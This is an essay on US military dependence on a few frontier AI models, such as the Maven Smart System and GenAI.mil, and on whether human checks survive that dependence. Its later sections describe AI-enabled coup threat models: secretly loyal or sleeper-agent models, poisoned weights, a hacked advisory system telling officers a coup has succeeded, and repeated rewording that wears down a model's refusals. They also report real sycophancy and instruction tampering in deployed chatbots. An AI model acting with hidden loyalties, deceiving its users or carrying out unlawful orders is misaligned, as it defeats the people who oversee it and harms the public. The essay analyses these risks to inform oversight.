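# Military and critical reliance on a few frontier AI systems, and what becomes of human oversight

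## What it means to depend on a few AI systems

Armed forces, banks, hospitals and government departments now use AI models trained by a handful of companies for consequential work. People who worry about this tend to have two concerns. The first is whether staff can still catch an error or refuse an order once software does the reading and sorting for them. The second is whether the institution could keep working if the system failed or its maker withdrew it. The US military's path to such dependence is fairly well documented in public, and its main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, is a good example.

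### From sensor to strike

Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System for American forces. The most detailed public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The account draws on official demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents, so it describes the system largely as its makers and users present it.

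The platform takes in data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and written intelligence. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 sources feeding it in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan the video and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts review the labels. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can then take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English and suggest courses of action. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC interviews, language models also helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Once a user has picked a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and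 the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface.

CSIS credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

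The drop of 1,980 people in that last comparison is not an equal loss of human scrutiny. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the programme behind Maven, says staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But some of the people who moved data by hand presumably also looked at it. CSIS says the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rate for either cell.

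### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The families that matter most in the American case are Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). A *base model* is the trained model on which many products and copies run, so a hundred assistants with different names may all run on the same one. A *supplier* is a company that trains, hosts or licenses an AI system to an institution. One system can have several suppliers. Claude, for example, reached American defence users through Palantir, on Amazon's cloud, as Wei and Shu recount in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026).

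Maven is a *decision-support system*, meaning software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. An *autonomous weapon*, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human decisions once someone has activated it. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But an officer who approves every line of a ranked list because there is no time to do anything else is still, on paper, using decision support.

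We therefore need a stricter standard than a person's presence. A *human check* is a person with the information, time, skill and authority to stop or change an action, and some willingness to do so. The officer at the Maven screen would need to be able to open the original image behind the yellow box, have minutes to study it, know what a wrong label looks like, and be free to reject the label without a superior's permission. The officer would also need to be willing to slow down an operation that the commander wants to go fast. Wei and Shu argue that the system's design must let staff reject an output without breaking the workflow and see which model version and data produced it, and that no output may set off an attack by itself. Their argument is conceptual and is not based on an experiment.

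*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, can make a check fail even when all the other conditions hold. Training is one remedy, and the Pentagon has been slow to staff it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which found that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that the shortfall could make it harder to teach service members when not to defer to a machine.

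*Resilience* is the ability to keep an essential function going when a system fails or its supplier withdraws it. It depends heavily on *substitutability*, which is how quickly and fully another system can take over. *Vendor lock* is dependence on one supplier that makes switching slow or costly. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly separate systems for a shared reason. For example, three applications may all stop working when the base model they share goes down.

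### How commercial models entered the US military

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery, when the military's cameras recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, the main early partner, pulled out a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The Maven Smart System grew out of this programme. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function.

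The ceiling of the 2024 contract rose from $480 million to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to Newsmax. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding. By September 2026 every combatant command used it, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The number of individual users is less certain. CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 assumes that a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 doubled every six months, the growth rate Palantir claims.

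Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Stanley regards this as an advantage, since the company carries the burden of development and the department can keep asking for changes during the licence. The same contract can also have the drawback that Toh and Mullins see, which is that a military that rents its models and data pipelines has limited capacity to control or oversee them.

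Frontier models arrived later than the image-recognition software. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks, where it became the first frontier model in use. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out more complex tasks and acts on them (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In May 2026 it reached agreements for classified work with eight companies, not including Anthropic. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their use, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

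In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for everyday unclassified work, to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offered only Gemini at first, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform passed one million users within two months of its launch and had almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The latest count, more than 2 million (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), covers a single week, whereas the official milestones had counted everyone who had ever logged on.

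Heavy use is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), two anonymous officials describe different experiences with AI at work. One had told his team not to bring him any product they had not run through AI at least once. The other complained that GenAI.mil could not access his inbox or let him build agents, and that in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription he could do what took four hours on government systems. An outage would affect an office like the first sooner than one like the second, but user figures count both equally.

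Wei and Shu note that NATO, like the United States, has acquired the Maven Smart System, and TVN24 reports that some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. A serious fault in Maven might therefore affect several armed forces at once, though how far it spread would depend on which underlying components their installations share.

### Four layers at which to count

An AI system can be described in four layers. The chips that train and run the models are at the bottom. The cloud, meaning the data centres and hosting services where the models run, is above them. The base model comes next, and the application, the part the user sees, is on top. Users may depend on a few providers at any one layer but have many to choose from at the layer above or below it.

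In the summer of 2026, the many different AI agents on GenAI.mil depended on a single model family. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, reported that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the platform's first six months. Gemini was then the only model family available, so a flaw in it could have shown up in all of those agents at once.

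Later that year, Maven had the opposite arrangement, with more than one model on a single platform. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven's users now had both ChatGPT and Grok, and called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Having both reduces dependence on any one model, but it doesn't help an officer when Palantir's platform fails, and the older systems that Maven replaced may no longer be available as a backup.

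Security classification can also hide dependence on a single model. In February 2026 the Pentagon had contracts with four frontier companies, but only Claude was available on classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The other three models ran only on unclassified systems, so a classified targeting cell could not use them.

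A list of suppliers can mislead in the same way. The eight companies of May 2026 include Nvidia, which designs chips, and Oracle, which rents out cloud capacity, and neither could replace OpenAI's model if it failed. Two rival models may also run on the same cloud and the same make of chip. Judging how exposed a particular function is therefore requires counting the suppliers at each layer, finding the layer with the fewest, and estimating how long it would take to bring in a substitute there.

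### The number of systems and the amount of oversight

The number of AI systems an institution depends on and the amount of control humans have over them are separate variables, and every combination is possible. Public argument often treats "a few systems" and "little human control" as one complaint. Of the four examples below, the two on the left are based on real platforms and the two on the right are hypothetical.

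| | A person checks each consequential output | Nobody checks each output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One base model** | Maven in early 2026, as Palantir describes it: Claude is the only language model, analysts review the labels and an officer approves every strike | Thousands of agents on one base model sort requests and fill in forms overnight, and no one reads the results |
| **Several base models** | A staff officer drafts a supply plan on GenAI.mil with Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok and goes through it line by line before signing | Armed drones from several makers, each with its own software, attack without any further human decision |

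The drones in the bottom right of the table would probably score well on resilience, since no single company's failure would ground them all, but they would have no human check. The officers in the targeting cell at the top left may be scrupulous, but they would have no language model if Claude became unavailable. Buying a second model would move the targeting cell down a row without giving anyone more time to look at the image, and training more reviewers would not help keep the platform running.

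Maven's place in the left-hand column is open to dispute because it relies on what the company says about approval. The table cannot show whether an officer with a thousand targets in a day has time to check them properly.

The two variables are also partly linked in practice. A reviewer with two models can compare their answers and might catch an error that would have gone unnoticed with only one. But a reviewer who has worked with a single system for years may know its particular failings better than someone who switches among four. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement over policy depends on the answer.

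Supporters of relying on the few best systems argue that the most capable models make fewer mistakes, and that an institution can test and supervise two or three systems far more thoroughly than twenty. Critics reply that the people who approve the output gradually lose the information, time, skill and will to refuse it, until their approval becomes a formality. Others want many suppliers, or models under state control, including *open-weight models* (whose published parameters let users run them without the maker's involvement), so that no single company's failure or refusal can stop an essential function.

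## The case for relying on the few best systems

In the Department of War's AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told senior commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted the newest frontier models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and told officials to clear obstacles in security authorisation, testing and certification. He reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

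Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, makes a similar argument. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), and TechSpot quotes him as saying the new tools should bring "absolute decision superiority". On a 2025 panel with Michael, transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, Admiral Samuel Paparo described decision superiority as a contest over which side can best see, understand, decide, act and learn. Paparo commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific.

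None of these officials argues for a single supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael as saying of the AI companies "I want all of them", because he needs redundancy. Hegseth's memorandum requires systems whose components other firms can replace. Three days later, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he blamed high costs and slow delivery on the consolidation of the defence industry into a handful of contractors. These officials defend constant access to the few models at the frontier. The case for this access rests on capability, cost, security and military competition.

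### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 61 per cent chance of finishing the job (0.99 to the power of 50). A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time has only about a 22 per cent chance, even though the two look almost equal on a test of single questions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete a task of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, 97 per cent accuracy allows about 23 steps, 99 per cent about 69, and 99.5 per cent about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test may matter a great deal on a long task.

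They then tested models on a task that needed no planning and no outside knowledge. Each model had a dictionary that gave every word a number. The model received one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the numbers. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. In a separate test of models that reason before answering, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Both models are now old, but the gap suggests that the best model can be far ahead of the second best on long tasks, at least when adding up numbers.

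The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption is too optimistic for models that answer without reasoning first. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, these models made more errors afterwards, and using larger models didn't fix this. The reasoning models did not have this problem. The second assumption is too pessimistic, since agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

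Researchers have not settled whether AI agents become more or less likely to fail as a real task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed a constant failure rate, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). His later paper, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that the rate probably falls. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data cannot establish this. An agent's failure rate could stay constant within each task but be higher on some tasks than on others. The long tasks it completed would then mostly be the easy ones, so its failure rate would seem to fall with length. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's analysis of them leans towards a rising rate for five frontier models, but only under assumptions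 that the data cannot verify. In a newer release of the data, the result also depends on how researchers obtained the human completion times.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agents had evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs none of them acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample also excludes every run in which the agents recovered, so the figures don't show how often agents correct their mistakes. They do suggest that when long jobs fail, the cause is often an early, uncorrected error.

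Even if the formula is roughly right, the better model's 61 per cent success rate is too low for it to plan strikes or handle a hospital's drug orders alone. To finish all 50 steps 99 times out of 100, a model could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Until models are that reliable, somebody has to catch the errors, and a reviewer who corrected two-thirds of the weaker model's errors as they happened would make it as reliable as the stronger one working alone. The choice of model also matters less on short jobs. Over five steps, the stronger model would succeed about 95 per cent of the time and the weaker one about 86 per cent. The capability argument is therefore most persuasive for agents that work unattended for long stretches.

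### What another model costs

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, describes the cost of skilled staff, computing and data as prohibitive for smaller states, especially as export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. Those states can license a commercial model instead. Hegseth also wants the US military's own AI to draw on private investment, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

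Adding a second commercial model is far cheaper than training one, but the licence is only part of the cost. Engineers must connect the model to the institution's data and software, security officials must approve it for each classified network, testers must find out where it fails, and staff must learn to use it. Most of this costs about the same whether ten people use the model or ten thousand. Michael gave integration as the reason the Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, he says classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". According to Ma, Michael also said that Anthropic's rivals had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work alongside their customers.

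Little public information exists about how long approval takes. Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of the defence start-up EdgeRunner AI, told Military Times that clearance for Impact Level 6, a security designation for classified data, normally takes 18 months or longer, but that the military had told his company it could get clearance in three. This is one supplier's account, and the three months were a forecast. The Pentagon does not appear to have published what an approval costs.

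Even these rough approval times matter for planning. In early 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. A replacement that entered normal approval on the day of his order would have arrived at least a year after the deadline, while one on Saltsman's faster schedule would have arrived three months before it.

To take a made-up example, suppose a command would lose $20 million worth of work for every month without a language model. It puts the chance of losing its supplier at 5 per cent a year. A second model, already approved, would spare it 12 months of waiting. As insurance, the second model is worth 0.05 × 12 × $20 million, or $12 million a year. A third model helps only if the first two are both lost. If the two losses are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent, and the third model is worth about $600,000 a year. If each model costs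 $3 million a year to keep ready, the command should pay for the second and skip the third, unless the third is better at some of the work.

The 30-day rule makes the fixed costs recur. If four suppliers each release four new versions a year, testers have 16 models to examine, and each one may fail in new ways. But an institution doesn't have to pay for everything again with each supplier. A common interface, a library of test cases and a secure data centre can serve several models, which is the purpose of the replaceable components that Hegseth ordered. The cost argument therefore supports limiting the number of suppliers, but not to just one.

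### Guarding and inspecting fewer models

A thief can copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, and an insider can alter them. In the podcast interview that Ma reports on, Michael said a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to hallucinate on purpose. Each additional model gives security officials another company's staff, servers and updates to watch. A fixed team of testers can spend five times as long on each model if it has two to inspect rather than ten.

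But reliance on fewer models also makes any compromise that the testers miss more damaging. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a serious compromise in a given year. An institution with four suppliers then has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one compromise, if the risks are independent. Four suppliers are worse than one for protecting secrets that every model can read, because a single breach is enough to leak them. But they are much better if the danger is sabotage that leaves a headquarters with no working model, because all four would have to fail at the same time. An institution that mainly fears spies therefore has reason to keep fewer models than one that mainly fears sabotage.

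Having fewer models to inspect helps only if testers have the time and staff to inspect them. Under Hegseth's rule, testers would have at most 30 days between a model's public release and its deployment, unless the supplier gave them earlier access. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI was also short of staff.

### The race with China

At the Reagan Foundation panel, Michael said the United States was ahead because the four leading AI companies and the most advanced chips were American. He worried that China could set priorities from the top, combine its data faster and assign more people to AI research. He also said America's adversaries follow no rules in using AI.

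The argument from competition is that the side that decides faster has an advantage. If one headquarters needs an hour to understand a change on the battlefield and plan a response, and an equally armed opponent needs six, the situation the slower one planned for may no longer exist by the time it acts. Paparo wants faster decisions because they could let him achieve his objectives while losing fewer people and less equipment, money and time. He is willing to accept "a little bit more legal risk" to reduce the physical risk to his troops, though he says commanders must not lose human agency over offensive operations.

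It's less clear that tempo depends on having the very best model. Horacio Rozanski, the head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, told the same panel that the race was also about who gets the most adoption and who uses AI most effectively for national security. He thought China's approach relied less on building the best models than on getting people to use its models. His example was Alibaba's Qwen model family, which some Silicon Valley firms had chosen because it was cheaper. A force that uses a slightly weaker model everywhere could well be faster than one still waiting for approval to use a better model.

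As part of his strategy, Hegseth also gave every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the Pentagon's seven lead projects. FPRI (2026), a foreign policy research institute, sees this as a way to spread AI throughout the Pentagon.

Procurement was the main source of delay in one Marine Corps project. According to Military Times, Smack Technologies, a company with 19 employees, delivered a prototype in October 2025 that cut a months-long planning process to roughly 15 minutes. The project then stalled because the budget for full production was more than a year away, and it resumed only after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. The Marines lost more time waiting for the budget than a slightly better model could plausibly have saved them.

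The argument also has no obvious stopping point. A rival can use the same reasoning, and then any safeguard that takes time starts to look like a disadvantage to both sides. To decide how much testing or review to give up, a commander needs to know how much speed that would gain and how many more errors would get through, and can't work out either from the claim that speed wins.

### How long a lead lasts

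Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in AI capability changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leading model stayed ahead for about seven weeks. If the Pentagon deployed such a model 30 days after release, the model would have less than three weeks left in the lead. At the average rate from February 2024 to June 2026, the lead would change about eleven times during an 18-month approval process.

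Edwards and Emberson, also of Epoch, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, which can still matter for difficult work. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long. If the frontier model finishes a job half the time, the constant-error formula implies that the trailing model finishes it about 36 per cent of the time. If progress is faster, the gap is wider. These are averages across general tests, so the lag on a particular military or medical task could be larger or smaller.

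Short leads are a good reason to want access to frontier models, but they don't justify committing to one supplier. If small differences in capability matter, an institution must be able to change models every couple of months, which means having several suppliers connected and approved in advance. If they don't, a model that is slightly behind will do, and an open-weight model may be good enough. Someone who prefers a single supplier could answer that staff learn a model's faults and that a seven-week lead isn't worth the disruption of switching. That is a sensible reason to stay with a familiar model, but anyone who gives it accepts that having the best one isn't decisive.

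The Pentagon soon had reason to regret losing access to Anthropic's models. By May 2026 it had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. But Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Defense One reported that the Pentagon was interested in the model and that the government had drafted policies to let agencies use it.

Rand Waldron, an executive at Oracle, expects different models to be best for writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and targeting. He told Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Using four providers would give the Pentagon a better chance of having whichever model is ahead at a given time. But a second model can take over from the first only on networks where officials have already approved it, and in software that already works with it.

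## The case that such reliance removes human checks

Critics of heavy reliance on AI see the people between an order and its execution as a safeguard, not just a source of delay, because an order that needs many people to carry it out can fail when some of them object. Two works from early 2025 set out this view most fully. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a leader could deliberately use AI to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting against them.

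The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governing a country, or using force on a large scale, has needed many cooperating people.
2. Some of those people can refuse an order, delay it, report it or leak it.
3. AI lets fewer people do the same work.
4. Copies of one model follow the same instructions.
5. So whoever sets those instructions meets fewer obstacles.

### People as points of refusal

Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use discretion when they apply the law, and that soldiers and police can question or refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. A government also can't do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its security forces, because those forces could overthrow it or let others do so.

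A rough calculation shows why headcount might matter. Suppose an unlawful operation fails if anyone involved refuses or leaks, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. With 2,000 people, about the size of the Iraq war's targeting cell, the chance that the operation fails is about 86 per cent. With 20 people, the number the 18th Airborne Corps needed with Maven, it is 2 per cent.

This probably overstates how well the larger staff worked as a check. Most of the 2,000 would have seen only a fragment of the operation, and a single leak often doesn't stop an operation. People also watch one another before deciding whether to refuse. One refusal makes the next easier, so refusals tend to come in clusters or not at all.

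A thousand copies of one model, however, offer little more than one chance of refusal, because nearly all of them will respond to an order in the same way. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) recounts two incidents from spring 2025 that show how widely one company's change can spread. ChatGPT became excessively agreeable after OpenAI began using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. xAI's Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The public noticed both problems quickly because the answers were so odd, but fewer people would be able to notice a subtler change on a classified network.

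### Replacement, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought describes three ways AI could help a leader get around these people. All three assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and is far more capable than the models of April 2025.

The most direct way to remove human checks is to replace staff with AI that is loyal to the leader, meaning that its developers have trained it to put that person's instructions first. This could happen without anyone intending a coup. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Forethought notes that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators.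 Removing the operators would therefore remove the legal check, unless someone built one into the machine. A plotter would need to control only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army or ministry that uses it but works for someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that trained it. Soldiers and officials can't refuse to take part, because they don't know anything is wrong. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Forethought considers this kind of deception basic and easy to discover for now, and planting it in a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. Planting a secret loyalty would become much easier if AI took over AI research at the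 company, because an executive could then have one generation of models plant the loyalty in the next, with few or no engineers watching.

Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the army uses no AI. If a few executives or officials had much stronger models than everyone else, they could use them to break into government networks, build weapons in secret or plan a seizure of power, and they might succeed even if every soldier stayed loyal to the constitution.

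In the scenario closest to present practice, an army still consists of people but relies on AI for strategic advice. It has several suppliers, but most officers use the same system because it is better than the others. Plotters hack that system and have it tell all its users at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer can still refuse to go along with the coup but believes that nobody else will refuse.

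### Losing the check without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service. Rulers who needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens' cooperation less and tend to be less accountable to them. AI could have a similar effect if it did most of the work and taxes on the resulting profits funded the state.

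Competition between states and the appeal of AI administrators that don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle would push all states in this direction. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians relying on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

Oil is an imperfect precedent. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work. The theory also requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in most jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. An army that automated its targeting staff but recruited its pilots, mechanics and infantry from the public would still depend on that public.

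### Moscow and Beijing

The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 offers some evidence that people do refuse. A group of senior officials, including the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the opposition from the republic's parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to defend it. The plotters wanted special forces, including the KGB's Alpha Group, to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Alpha's officers refused, several military commanders held back, and the assault never took place. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops and the coup collapsed.

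The plotters also made mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin on the first morning, when Alpha's men were already near his country house. Officers who later described their refusal had good reason to exaggerate it. But the plotters needed these officers to act and had no one ready to replace them.

When the Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing in May 1989, crowds blocked the first columns of soldiers and argued with them, and the soldiers withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. The army replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison. His troops obeyed other officers and went in. On the night of 3 June, the army shot its way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people and possibly thousands.

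The two cases support the claim that some people can refuse orders, but not that refusal reliably works. Xu's refusal failed because his superiors could replace him and other commanders obeyed, whereas in Moscow commanders in several services held back at the same time. Even in Beijing, human resistance delayed the government by two weeks. Crowds can't persuade robot soldiers to withdraw unless the robots were designed to respond to argument.

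The Moscow case also suggests that the size of a staff matters less than my rough arithmetic implied, or at least less than who serves on it. The Soviet Union had millions of soldiers, but the outcome depended heavily on a few hundred at the decisive point. Replacing the 1,980 people who gather data may therefore remove less of a check than replacing the last 20, who approve and carry out the strikes.

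Some refusals matter even when the order is still carried out. Forethought cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the third-ranking official carried out the order. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had no comparable effect, since Palantir took over the work.

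### Obedience, logs and liability

When software replaces people's colleagues, they may lose the example of someone else refusing an order. In the best-known of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum because an experimenter told them to. A sceptic could conclude that most people obey anyway, so little would be lost by replacing them. But in another version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers went up to the maximum. Soldiers may behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory.

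The critics' argument doesn't depend on refusal being common. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely see even attempted coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If so, the check works mostly by discouraging leaders from giving the order. This is plausible but hard to test, because orders never given leave no record and stable democracies are stable for other reasons too. The record of obedience suggests that human staff are a weak check on routine abuses. They probably matter most in extreme cases, such as an order to fire on a crowd.

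AI systems might also make some abuses easier to expose. A commander can deny a criminal order spoken in private, and witnesses forget or protect each other, but an instruction to an AI agent can leave a record that investigators can read years later. Forethought recommends keeping such logs and having AI systems alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. The logs would do little to expose a leader's abuses, however, if only that leader's own people could read them.

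Proof of an abuse doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, even if the state itself is immune from being sued. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have no one to sue, even with a log of every step, because the agent isn't a "person" under that law, the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and the state is still immune.

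A legislature could close this gap by making the officials who deployed the agent liable. It would be harder to replace the human warden's fear of prosecution, which can prevent the abuse.

### Models that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build the restraint into the agents. They define a "law-following" AI as one that is loyal to the people it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and would bar any agent from certain government roles unless it is demonstrably law-following. They are sceptical of banning AI agents from government altogether, because a ban would deny citizens better services, foreign rivals might not do the same, and governments may need trusted AI to oversee AI they don't trust.

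If AI models refused unlawful requests, they could be a stronger check than human staff, because every copy would refuse and an official couldn't find a more pliable one. But the official could keep rewording the request. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it refuses 50 attempts in a row is only about 8 per cent. A human subordinate would remember the first request and might report it. Reviewers who read the logs could partly make up for this, and Forethought recommends that they look across many sessions, since a plot may look harmless in any one of them.

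The law is also an incomplete guide. Forethought points out that planting a secret loyalty in a model may not be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and a leader could use AI to draft justifications that a law-following system would accept.

A more basic problem is that whoever controls a model's training also controls its refusals. The Chinese army had to find officers willing to take Xu's place. A government that trained its own models could try to remove a refusal by retraining, and every copy that received the update would change. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them government power. This verification requires examiners whom the leader can't overrule or dismiss, and a government can also cut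 the offices that do the testing.

One answer is to separate control of the model's training from military command. If a company trains the model and the army uses it under contract, a leader who wants to change what it refuses to do must persuade the company or find another supplier. The human check then moves from soldiers to the company's staff, and lasts only as long as they still control the training. This also gives a private firm some power over how the state uses force. Emil Michael objects to that. Toh and Mullins quote him as saying that the military's rules can't be in one private company's hands. Forethought would let both companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects.

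### What depends on having few systems

Much of this argument would hold with any number of AI systems, because the number of systems doesn't determine how much control humans keep. A ministry that replaced 1,000 officials with agents from ten suppliers, all trained to obey the minister, would have nobody left who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues' argument likewise depends on how much work AI takes over, not on how many companies supply it.

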